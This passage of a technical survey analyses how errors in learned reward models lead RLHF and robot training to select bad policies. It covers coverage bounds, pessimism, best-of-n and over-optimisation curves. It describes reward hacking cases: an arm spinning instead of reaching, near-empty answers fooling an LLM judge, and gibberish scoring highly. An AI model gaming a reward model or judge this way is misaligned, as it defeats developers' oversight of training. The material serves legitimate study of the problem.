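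The result helps little for language models when each token counts as a step. The situation at each step then contains all the text so far, so the last step alone identifies the whole answer, and the two ratios are equal.

### Squared error and the value of one policy

Tang and colleagues carry out the change of measure with squared errors. In the notation used here, their result without the sampling terms is

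|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ √(1 + χ²(d_π ‖ D)) × √(E_D (R̂ − R)²).

The χ² divergence is the variance of the ratio d_π/D under D, and 1 + χ² is the average of the squared ratio. Tang and colleagues call the square root of this average the χ² coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues define their coverage coefficient as the average of the ratio over the policy's own answers, which equals 1 + χ², so the χ² coefficient is the square root of theirs. The inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. This step doesn't need Tang and colleagues' assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

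For the policy that always answers C, the average squared ratio is 0.01 × 100² = 100, so the coefficient is 10. The square root of the average squared error is 0.12, so the limit is 10 × 0.12 = 1.2. This equals the difference between the policy's learned return of 1.2 and its true return of 0.

This limits the value error of a single policy, meaning the gap between its return under R̂ and its return under R. It doesn't limit regret, so a developer can know a policy's return almost exactly and still have a bad policy. For example, a policy that copies the frequencies in D has a coefficient of 1, so its value error is at most 0.12, and the actual error is 0.012. Yet the policy answers A less than half the time, and its regret is 0.505.

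Limiting regret with this inequality requires applying it to both π* and π̂ and adding the results, as in the derivation above. The coefficient for always answering A is √2.02 = 1.42, so the sum is (1.42 + 10) × 0.12 = 1.37. This limit is slightly looser than the 1.22 from absolute errors.

When errors are evenly spread, squared errors give the smaller limit. Suppose R̂ were 0.012 too high or too low on every answer. ε would still be 0.012, and the limit from absolute errors would still be 1.22. But the root of the average squared error would now also be 0.012, so the squared version would limit regret to (1.42 + 10) × 0.012 = 0.14. A tester who computes both averages can use whichever limit is smaller.

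Using squared error doesn't solve the problem of having many possible answers. With a billion possible answers, some policy has a coefficient of at least √10⁹, or about 32,000. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 then requires an average squared error of about 10⁻¹¹ or less.

### Different prompts and different answers

The distribution on which R̂ is used can differ from D because the prompts are different or because the policy answers them differently. Tang and colleagues separate the two. They show that the χ² coefficient is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. The prompt factor is

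√( E over labelled prompts of (frequency in use / frequency in the labelled data)² ),

and the policy factor is the χ² coefficient for the answers to a single prompt, taken at the prompt where it is largest.

Suppose 90% of the labelled prompts are general questions and 10% are about programming, but users ask both kinds equally often. The average squared ratio is 0.9 × (0.5/0.9)² + 0.1 × (0.5/0.1)² = 2.78, and the prompt factor is its square root, 1.67. Suppose also that every prompt has three answers like A, B and C, and that R̂ overrates C by 1.2 on programming prompts only. The average squared error on the labelled distribution is 0.1 × 0.0144 = 0.00144, and its square root is 0.038. A policy that always answers C has a value error of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 on users' prompts. The policy factor alone would give a limit of 10 × 0.038 = 0.38, which is too low, but including the prompt factor raises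 the limit to 0.63.

The prompt factor depends only on the two sets of prompts, so developers can estimate it before they train a policy and reduce it by labelling a more representative set. In the example, adding programming prompts would be enough. The policy factor depends on how far training moves the policy from the answers in the data, and better prompts don't change it. This factor is calculated at the worst prompt, so the product of the two factors can be much too high if the policy changes a lot on a few rare prompts and hardly at all on the others.

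### Covering one policy or every policy

The limit on regret contains both C* and Ĉ. C* is large only if the data lack good answers, which developers can often avoid by including answers from capable models or people. Ĉ depends on the errors of R̂, so a developer who wants a guarantee before training has to assume the largest coverage ratio of any policy that training might produce.

Researchers call the two requirements single-policy coverage and all-policy coverage. Jia and colleagues explain that once a learned reward is fixed, optimising it with any standard algorithm requires all-policy coverage.

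The difference affects how much data is needed. Jia and colleagues cite earlier results in which the number of samples needed for a regret of at most r is on the order of C/r². C is the largest ratio of any policy in the worst case, and C* when only the best policy needs to be covered. For r = 0.1 and the ratios in the three-answer example, this gives about 200 samples with single-policy coverage and 10,000 with all-policy coverage, ignoring constants.

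Once π̂ is trained, a developer could in principle compute Ĉ, but this requires the probability of each answer under D, which is hard to obtain when people or many different models wrote the answers. Ĉ is also a maximum over all answers, so a sample from the policy can easily miss the answer that determines it.

### Choosing by a lower limit

Pessimism is a way to do without all-policy coverage. Instead of choosing the policy with the highest learned return, the developer subtracts a margin for possible error from each policy's learned return and chooses the policy with the highest result. Call this lower limit L(π), and suppose it is valid, so that L(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy. If π̂ now stands for the policy with the highest L, its regret is

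J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − J(π̂)].

L(π*) − L(π̂) can't be positive because π̂ has the highest L. L(π̂) − J(π̂) can't be positive because L is a lower limit. Only J(π*) − L(π*) remains, and it concerns the best policy alone. If the margin is the change-of-measure limit C(π) × range(R) × ε, then

regret ≤ 2 × range(R) × C* × ε.

In the three-answer example, always answering A has a lower limit of 1 − 2.02 × 0.012 = 0.976. The lower limit for always answering C is 1.2 − 100 × 0.012 = 0. Of the policies that always give the same answer, pessimism thus selects the right one, and it guarantees a regret of at most 0.048 from exactly the same R̂ and the same ε. (If mixed policies are allowed, the highest lower limit belongs to one that answers A 98% of the time and C 2% of the time. Its regret is 0.02.)

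The guarantee also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the data need not cover the best policy. Huang and colleagues cite a result of this kind for learning from a fixed set of comparisons, where the trained policy can compete with any policy that the data cover well. For example, a policy that copies D has a coverage ratio of 1 and a true return of 0.495. A pessimistic choice therefore has a true return of at least 0.495 − 2 × 0.012 = 0.471, whereas choosing the policy with the highest Ĵ gives a true return of 0.

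Lee and colleagues prove both kinds of guarantee for squared error, after centring the functions on each prompt. If γ_N is an upper limit on the root of the average centred squared error, then regret is at most 2γ_N√(C − 1). For the policy with the highest learned return, C is the all-policy coverage over answers that some candidate could put first. For the pessimistic policy, C is the coverage of the best policy only. In the example γ_N is 0.119, so the limit is 2.38 for the first policy and 0.24 for the pessimistic one. The 1 is subtracted because centred errors average zero over D, so a policy that copies D has an average error of zero.

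Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show how to construct the lower limit when the data consist of comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit the weights to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Collect all weights that are close enough to the fitted ones to be plausible. The allowed distance is small for combinations of features that the comparisons test often and large for those they rarely test.
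3. Score every policy with the plausible weights that are worst for it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Comparisons show only differences in reward, so the method scores each policy relative to a fixed reference point. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as this point. With high probability, the resulting policy's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, as long as the data cover the best policy relative to the reference point.

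They also give a case in which pessimism is necessary. There are four answers and two relevant features. One feature lowers the true reward by 1 and the other raises it by 0.1. Answer W has both features (true reward −0.9), X has only the harmful one (−1), Y has neither (0) and Z has only the useful one (0.1), so Z is best. The data contain n − 1 comparisons between W and X but only one between X and Y.

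A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula prefers X to Y in that single comparison 27% of the time. When this happens, the fit gives the harmful feature a positive weight, and the learned reward can favour W or X over Z, which loses at least 1 in reward. The expected regret of the policy with the highest learned reward stays above 0.1 no matter how large n is. This resembles the two-option example of Chen and colleagues, in which one option was measured only once. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the pessimistic policy does well on the same data. Z never appears in any comparison, but it differs from Y only in the useful feature, which the comparisons between W and X measure, so the data cover Z well. Only one comparison measures the harmful feature, so its margin is large and the pessimistic policy avoids W and X.

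Pessimism requires information that developers may not have. Lee and colleagues point out that the learner must know a limit on the error of R̂ and the probability of each answer under D. If the reward model is fitted to individual ratings, the learner must also know in advance a limit on how far the ratings are from anything the model can represent. A safe worst-case value for that limit may be far too high.

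In this example, the developer needs only a rough estimate of the average absolute error, which is 0.012. With any guess between about 0.002 and 0.5, the pessimistic policy answers A at least 98% of the time. Below that range, the margin for C is too small, and the policy always answers C. Above it, the margins outweigh every difference in learned reward, and the policy copies D. The range is wide because C is so rare and R̂ is only 0.2 higher for C than for A. If that gap were larger, the lowest guess that works would be higher.

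Zhu and colleagues say that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and they regard the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a rough substitute. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, combining such a penalty with new comparisons in every round keeps total regret bounded without pessimism.

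A more direct approximation comes from *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026). If the uncertainty about an answer's reward follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper replaces the reward with

μ − βσ²/2,

where β is the optimisation pressure. The developer doesn't have to tune the weight on the variance, because it follows from the weight on the penalty. Suppose that R̂ is certain about A and has a standard deviation of 1 for C. With β = 1 the adjusted reward of C is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and A is ahead. With β = 0.1 it is 1.15, and C stays ahead, though at such low pressure the policy moves only slightly towards it.

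The adjustment works only if σ is large where R̂ is wrong. One way to estimate σ is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. If they all learned from the same two or three comparisons between A and C, they may all give C a score near 1.2. The estimated variance and the margin are then both close to zero.

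## How a nearly correct reward can select a bad policy

Even if ε is extremely small, the policy that maximises R̂ can be the worst one possible. The error at answer C is one instance of a construction that works for almost any task:

1. Choose a bad behaviour b that has a small probability p under D.
2. Set R̂(b) slightly above the highest true reward, by a margin δ.
3. Set R̂ equal to R everywhere else.

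R̂ is then wrong only about b, by at most range(R) + δ. Averaging over D multiplies this error by p, so

ε ≤ p × (1 + δ / range(R)).

Since b has the highest learned reward, the policy that maximises R̂ always chooses it. If b is the worst behaviour available, the normalised regret is 1. If D never contains b, ε is zero.

For answer C, p is 0.01 and the margin δ is 0.2. Training would have selected the same policy with a margin of 0.001, which gives an average error ε of 0.01001.

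With many prompts, b can be a rule that picks one bad answer to each prompt, such as refusing every request. R̂ then scores each of these answers just above the best answer to the same prompt, and p is the share of answers in the data that follow the rule.

In tasks with many steps, b can be everything that a bad policy does. If R̂ exceeds the highest true reward by δ wherever that policy goes, no other policy has a higher learned return. A single error is often enough, because a policy can return to the same situation repeatedly. Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 1 at every step by doing its job, or spend ten steps moving to a corner where it earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, ten steps of discounting reduce the return by about 10%, so the robot's optimal policy under R̂ is to go to the corner and stay there once R̂ assigns the corner 1.11 per step. The corner may appear in D only once in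 a million cases.

The construction assumes that training maximises R̂ completely. With a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the harm also depends on the optimisation pressure.

### Many rare behaviours

Probabilities under D add up to 1, so at most 1,000 different behaviours can have a probability of 0.001 or more. If a task has a million ways to fail, at least 999,000 of them are rarer than that, and the construction works for each one with an ε of about 0.001 or less. Adding examples of one failure to the data leaves a smaller share for the others.

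More ways to fail also mean more chances for R̂ to overrate one of them. In the statistical account of Liu and colleagues, accuracy on average is therefore not enough, because the outcome depends on the true reward of the answer that optimisation selects, and R̂ may greatly overrate that answer.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that C in the three-answer example stands for K different worthless answers, which share its probability of 0.01 equally. R̂ is exact on A and B, and its errors on the K answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The average absolute error on these answers is about 0.24, so ε is about 0.0024 for any K.

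A worthless answer scores higher than A if its error exceeds 1, which has a probability of about 0.0004. The chance that at least one answer does so is 4% with K = 100 and 99% with K = 10,000. The errors average zero, but the largest of 10,000 is 1.16 on average, and optimisation selects the answer with that error.

Testing becomes harder too. With K = 10,000, about four answers score above A, and together they make up about four millionths of D. A tester would need about 700,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing one of them.

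Errors in the other direction do no harm here. If R̂ gave C a score of −1.2, A would have the highest learned reward and the regret would be zero, but ε would still be 0.012 because it uses absolute values.

### What would rule out the failure

A small enough limit on the reward model's largest error would rule out a bad policy. If R̂ is never off by more than M on any behaviour, its average error on any policy is at most M. The regret is then at most 2M in a one-step task, however rare the policy's answers are in the data, and at most 2M/(1 − γ) in a task with many steps. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 in a one-step task, M must be below 0.05. In the three-answer example, M is 1.2, a hundred times the average error.

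Random sampling can't establish a limit on the reward model's largest error. A sample without large errors shows only that they are rare, and even rare errors can lead training to select a bad policy. A tester could label every possible answer if there were only three, but a language model has too many to label.

Testers can instead search for bad answers with high learned rewards. Finding one proves that the reward model makes a large error, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it makes none. The largest errors can be much larger than typical ones. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a top-ranked reward model gave average scores of −3.4 to random gibberish and 17.5 to good answers, but gave 34 to 44 to gibberish found by searching. Searching also takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and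 colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary training of a reward model and a policy took 224 GPU-hours, while the paper's method, which includes two rounds of searching for errors and correcting them, took 672.

Testers can also measure the error on the policies that optimisation can reach, in which case the limit on regret needs no coverage ratio. In the three-answer example, a single labelled answer from the trained policy would reveal the error at C. But testers can only draw answers from that policy after training it. If they then correct R̂, retraining may produce a different policy, and they have to repeat the test. Labels for the trained policy's answers also measure its true return directly, so testers then have less need for a score for R̂.

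*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for robots that can be done before training. Testers label runs of the initial policy by type of outcome and compare the average learned reward of each type. The paper's checks used 120 to 512 runs of the policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Such a check can only find failures that the initial policy already produces, and a few hundred runs would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million runs.

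### Whether fitting produces harmful errors

The construction proves that harmful reward functions with a low ε exist, but not that fitting a reward model to data produces one. The score of a rare behaviour depends on how the model generalises from common ones, and that generalisation can help or hurt.

If C resembles B, for example because both are off-topic, a model that gives B a reward of 0 will probably give C about 0 as well. If C resembles nothing in the data, its score may be close to an average. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. Across eight datasets, the predictions tended to move towards a constant, which was often close to the best single guess for the training data. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network,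 so its constant terms dominate the output.

In the three-answer example, the single guess that minimizes squared error is the average reward, 0.495. If R̂ gave C that score, ε would be about 0.005, A would still have the highest learned reward, and the regret would be zero.

This tendency doesn't reliably protect a reward model. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead a network. Training a policy on R̂ is also a search for inputs with unusual scores. Moreover, a reward model fitted to comparisons has no best single guess, because every constant fits the comparisons equally well.

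The way a reward model generalises can also make its errors grow in the direction that optimisation pushes the policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) gives the example of a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In most of the data the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, so moving it further back usually brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon back, even past the mouth and behind the person's head.

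They studied this task and two others, in which a robot arm reaches for a target or scratches an itch. For each task they used a known true reward, R, to label 52,326 comparisons, fitted a reward model, R̂, to them, and trained new policies on R̂. They also trained policies on R. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result for the policies trained on R̂, then the result for those trained on R.

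| Task | Ranking accuracy of R̂ on test data | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The policies trained on R̂ had the higher learned return in all three tasks, so the optimisation had worked and the reward model was at fault. In the reaching task, the reward model correctly ranked successful test runs above those in which the arm folded up. But the policy trained on it folded the arm and spun it very fast, and the reward model scored this above success.

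These results are strong evidence that ordinary fitting can produce harmful errors without anyone constructing them, but weaker evidence about ε, because ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of errors.

### Training new policies on a fixed reward

Some developers keep updating R̂ while the policy trains, using comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour. These comparisons can correct the errors that this policy encounters, but a different policy may encounter others. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. In a procedure called relearning, they froze the finished reward model, trained a new policy on it from scratch and scored that policy with the true reward.

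One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends mainly on its speed. They varied the original policy's total training time from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training time, they fitted ten reward models, each to 2,000 comparisons, and trained five new policies on each model. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

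McKinney and colleagues suggest that the data were the cause. After long training, most of the compared behaviour was already good, and few comparisons showed how to get from running badly to running well. A new policy starts out running badly, so it needs those comparisons most.

Another experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms. The policy earned reward for staying in the inner room, so the data contained little from the outer one. When the reward model was a single neural network, it sometimes gave very high scores to cells in the outer room. Some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the scores of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging reduces errors that differ between networks, but it wouldn't remove an error they all share,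 as might happen with the spoon.

Relearning doesn't always fail. In a smaller grid of 10 by 10 cells, longer training of the original policy did not noticeably harm the new policies. McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks and true rewards were simple, and that larger systems may fail for other reasons.

Later tests are also mixed. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports an experiment that continued training policies on a frozen reward model. In a task with a simulated walking robot, the learned return rose far above any achievable true return in only one run, and that run's true performance collapsed. The effect on average performance was therefore small and not statistically significant. Averaging over runs can hide a rare failure like this one, in the same way that ε can hide a rare error in the reward model.

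In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used comparisons to correct hand-written rewards that had led to bad policies. They could reliably train new policies on the repaired rewards with different random seeds. Longer optimisation maintained or improved performance in simulations of traffic and pandemic policy, but eventually worsened it in a simulation of insulin dosing. They also point out that correcting the reward of a few transitions may be enough to restore optimal performance. This is the construction in reverse, because a few changes to R̂ can also make its optimal policy good.

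### Whether optimisation finds the errors

Even if R̂ contains a harmful error, a training run may never reach it, because common training methods learn little from answers that the current policy almost never gives.

Bukharin and colleagues compared ordinary training with a deliberate search for errors in the learned reward. They used a large reward model as the true reward, R, and fitted a smaller one to its judgements. They counted an answer as a severe failure when its learned reward was above average for the prompt but its true reward was in the bottom 5%. The search found such answers for every test prompt. Policies trained on the learned reward for three times the best number of steps produced them for only 1.3% of prompts. These policies' answers were often good, with small flaws such as too much formatting.

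They also tested three leading reward models with human judges and a milder criterion, which required only that the reward model and the judges disagree about which of two answers was better. Overlong training produced such disagreements in 18–24% of cases, and deliberate search did so in 79–100%. A policy trained to look for harmful errors thus found them easily, but ordinary training mostly missed the worst ones.

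A policy in training sometimes finds the answers that its reward model wrongly scores highly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary training run that collapsed into nearly empty answers because the language model judging them marked them correct. Razin and colleagues found that reward models tend to cause such failures when they are accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own.

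Training can also make a bad behaviour more common even if it wasn't rare to begin with and doesn't have the highest learned reward. Luo and colleagues trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores camera images. Among runs of the initial policy, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Training on this reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share of runs that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When they trained on the simulator's measure of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

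The reward model gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes but far above the overall average of 0.32. Most other failures made little progress and scored low, so training replaced them with successes and wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues applied this reasoning to another task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube. They predicted that training would make stacking the wrong cube more common in one of three arrangements. Wrong-cube stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

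The drawer experiment shows that a good ranking score can be misleading, but its ε was not low. If a success counts as 1 and any failure as 0, the reported averages imply an ε of about 0.27. Scoring every run 0 would have given an ε of only 0.17, so ε would have indicated a problem that the ranking score did not.

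## How the method and strength of optimisation change the harm

In the three-answer example, the learned reward R̂ and its ε of 0.012 stay fixed while the optimiser gets stronger. The true reward first climbs from 0.495 to above 0.9, then drops to almost zero.

### More pressure under a KL penalty

If the reference policy matches D, the best policy for the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to D × exp(βR̂). The table shows how this policy changes as the optimisation pressure β grows. The last column gives its KL divergence from the reference policy in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

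| β | Learned reward | True reward | Share of C | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 2.06 |
| 40 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.46 |

Each extra unit of β multiplies A's odds against B by about 2.7, but C's odds against A by only about 1.2. At low β, optimisation therefore mostly replaces B with A. By β = 5 there is almost no B left, and raising β further can only replace A with C.

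For any pair of rewards, the rate at which true reward changes with β equals the covariance of R and R̂ over the policy's answers. In the example, this covariance is the share of A times (1 − average learned reward). It stays positive until the average learned reward reaches 1, A's learned reward, at β ≈ 4.6. True reward peaks there at 0.943. Beyond this point, A's learned reward is below the policy's average, so increasing β makes A rarer. The correlation between R and R̂ is 0.97 on D, but by β = 10 it is negative over the policy's answers.

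Making C rarer delays the collapse surprisingly little. C overtakes A at β = 19.5. If C made up one answer in a million instead of one in a hundred, ε would be 10,000 times smaller, but C would still overtake A at β ≈ 66. The pressure that a policy can withstand grows only with the logarithm of C's rarity. (*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the same exponential formula when it asks which answers developers should label.)

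A cap on the divergence doesn't separate good policies from bad ones either. The policy that always answers A has a KL divergence of 0.70, higher than the policy at β = 5. A cap loose enough to allow the best policy also allows some policies that answer C too often.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling involves no training. It draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest R̂. In the example it returns A if the draws contain at least one A and no C, so the true reward is

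0.99ⁿ − 0.495ⁿ.

This is 0.90 at n = 4, peaks at 0.93 at n = 6, and falls to 0.85 at n = 16 and 0.37 at n = 100. More draws make the sample more likely to contain a good answer, but also more likely to contain C.

Best-of-n can only return an answer it has drawn, so it returns each answer at most n times as often as the reference policy does. Its coverage ratio is therefore at most n, and R̂ overrates the returned answers by at most n × range(R) × ε on average. With n = 16, this limit is 0.192, close to the actual 0.178. A low ε therefore gives a useful guarantee when n is small.

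Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit the regret using squared error. Let s be the root of the average squared error on the reference policy's answers, which is 0.12 in the example. Let R_max be a limit on both rewards, and let C* here be the average, over the best policy's answers, of how many times more often it gives them than the reference policy does. If n is large enough compared with C*, the regret is at most a constant times

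R_max × C* × ln(R_max/s) / n + s√n.

The part divided by n reflects the risk of drawing no good answer, and s√n reflects errors in R̂. Balancing them gives an n proportional to

(R_max × C* × ln(R_max/s) / s)^(2/3).

If constants are ignored, this formula gives n = 13 for the example. The true reward there is 0.88, somewhat below its peak at n = 6.

At the balanced n, the limit on regret shrinks roughly in proportion to s^(2/3). If s is 0.001, for example, s^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times larger. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't improve on this rate in general, and that in some tasks its regret does grow like s√n. When the reference policy gives every one of the best policy's answers reasonably often, a well-chosen n lowers the regret to an amount proportional to s, apart from a logarithmic factor.

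No method that works from R̂ and samples of the reference policy can guarantee much less. For any such method and any C* of at least 16 that the task allows, some true reward and learned reward produce a regret of at least s√C*/4. The paper proposes a method that matches this rate. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the average squared ratio between the two policies. The resulting policy is

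π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (R̂(y) − λ)/w),

where w is the weight on the penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to one.

An answer's probability now grows linearly with its learned reward, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially. With w = 0.05, the policy in the example has a true reward of 0.94, compared with 0.48 under a KL penalty of the same weight (β = 20). The protection fails at w = 0.002, where the policy always answers C. For a fixed w, however, drawing more samples doesn't push performance below a guaranteed level. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method kept its gains.

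Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive a different limit on the regret of best-of-n:

M(√K̂ + √K*) + 2R_max √(½ ln(1 + (K̂ − 1)/n)).

M is the largest error of R̂ on any answer. K̂ is 1 divided by the reference policy's probability of the answers that R̂ scores highest, and K* is the same quantity for R. This limit falls as n grows, unlike a term that grows like √n, but it depends on M instead of the average error. In the example, M = 1.2, K̂ = 100 and K* = 2.02, so the limit never drops below 13.7, although no policy can have a regret above 1. The limit is informative only when M is small, and a low ε doesn't imply that.

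The same paper studies soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n draws at random with probabilities proportional to exp(βR̂). As n grows, the method approaches the policy in the table above. With β = 5, the true reward in the example tends to 0.94, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it tends to zero. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model and a weak reward model, a judge model's scores fell as n became large, but they fell less with soft best-of-n.

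Adding Gumbel noise to each score before picking the highest has the same effect. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) add such noise in *Privacy Without Regret* to protect the raters' data, and show that it also limits the exploitation of errors. If errors are normally distributed with variance v and the noise has scale σ, the average overestimate of the chosen answer tends to v/σ as the number of answers n grows, whereas without noise it grows without limit.

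### Rare errors and policy gradient

Best-of-n and the penalised optimum both depend on R̂ at every answer the reference policy can give. Policy gradient, the usual way to train language models on a reward, reacts much more slowly to rare answers. It samples answers from the current policy and makes those with above-average learned reward more likely. In the simplest case each answer has its own adjustable score, or logit, from which the policy computes probabilities. The logit of answer y then changes at the rate

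π(y) × (R̂(y) − average R̂).

The factor π(y) protects against rare errors. At the start of training in the example, A's logit rises at a rate of 0.244 and C's at 0.007, although C has the higher learned reward.

If exact gradient steps continue from D, the true reward reaches 0.61 after one unit of time and about 0.999 after a few thousand, a higher peak than any KL-penalised policy reaches with the same R̂. Meanwhile, C's share falls to about 0.0006 but never to zero. Once A dominates, C's score is still above average and A's is not, so C recovers and overtakes A after roughly 10,000 units. Stopping in time matters as much here as with the other methods, but the safe period is long.

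Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a general version of this delay. Suppose R̂ and R differ only on a set of answers whose total initial probability is p. Train one policy on each reward from the same starting point. Up to time T, the two policies assign probabilities that differ by at most τ for any set of answers, provided that

p ≤ 2τ / (Δ × exp(10B²T)).

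Here Δ is the largest error and B is the largest length of the feature vectors the policy uses to represent answers. The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1. Subtracting 0.2 from both rewards brings the example into this range without changing the training. With B = 1, T = 1, Δ = 1.2 and τ = 0.05, the initial probability must be below 3.8 in a million, and with T = 2 it must be below 1.7 in ten billion.

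C occurs one time in a hundred, which is far too often for this guarantee to apply. Yet after one unit of time the two policies in the example differ by less than 0.001, so the condition is much stricter than this case requires. The allowed probability shrinks exponentially with time, so the theorem is of little use for long training runs. It also assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a neural network.

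The argument leads Shang and colleagues to classify errors by their effect on training.

An error is usually benign if the answer is very unlikely at the start, or if its learned reward is below the initial policy's average. In the second case, training makes the answer rarer whatever its exact score. If R̂ gave B a score of −5, for example, ε would rise to about 2.5 but the policy would still move from B to A. (The exception is an answer that is truly the best, since underrating that one does cost reward.)

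The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one. Giving a bad answer a middling score can also do harm if the policy often gives that answer at the start of training. The policy may then keep giving mostly that answer for a long time, even though the best answer has the highest learned reward.

Some errors instead speed up training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 but is rare, a common answer has 0.8, and all others have −1. Training on the true reward first drives the policy towards the common answer, where the gradient almost vanishes. If R̂ wrongly gives that answer −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long when the best answer is rare enough. Because the error is large and falls on a common answer, it raises ε substantially even though it helps training.

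They found a similar effect in a language model trained to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, giving half the reward for either sometimes taught it only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it satisfied both could teach it both. With some constraints, however, half rewards worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed. They also used their categories to adjust ranking accuracy. Related work considers how much R̂ varies over the policy's answers.

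### Measured over-optimisation curves

Over-optimisation is the rise and then fall of true reward as optimisation pressure grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels for so many policies would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for R. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to these labels, optimised a policy on each, and tracked the policy's score under both the fitted model and the 6-billion-parameter model.

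With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in true reward closely followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

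Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true reward, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the initial policy. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the true reward at a given divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

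They also considered whether random noise in R̂ could explain the curves. If R is normally distributed and the errors are independent normal noise, better answers tend to have higher learned reward at every reward level. Optimisation then selects partly for noise, but true reward never falls. The measured true reward did fall, so the errors must have depended on R or had a different distribution.

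*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate R̂. The reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model the true rewards of different answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random share p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, no method can gain more than

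σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

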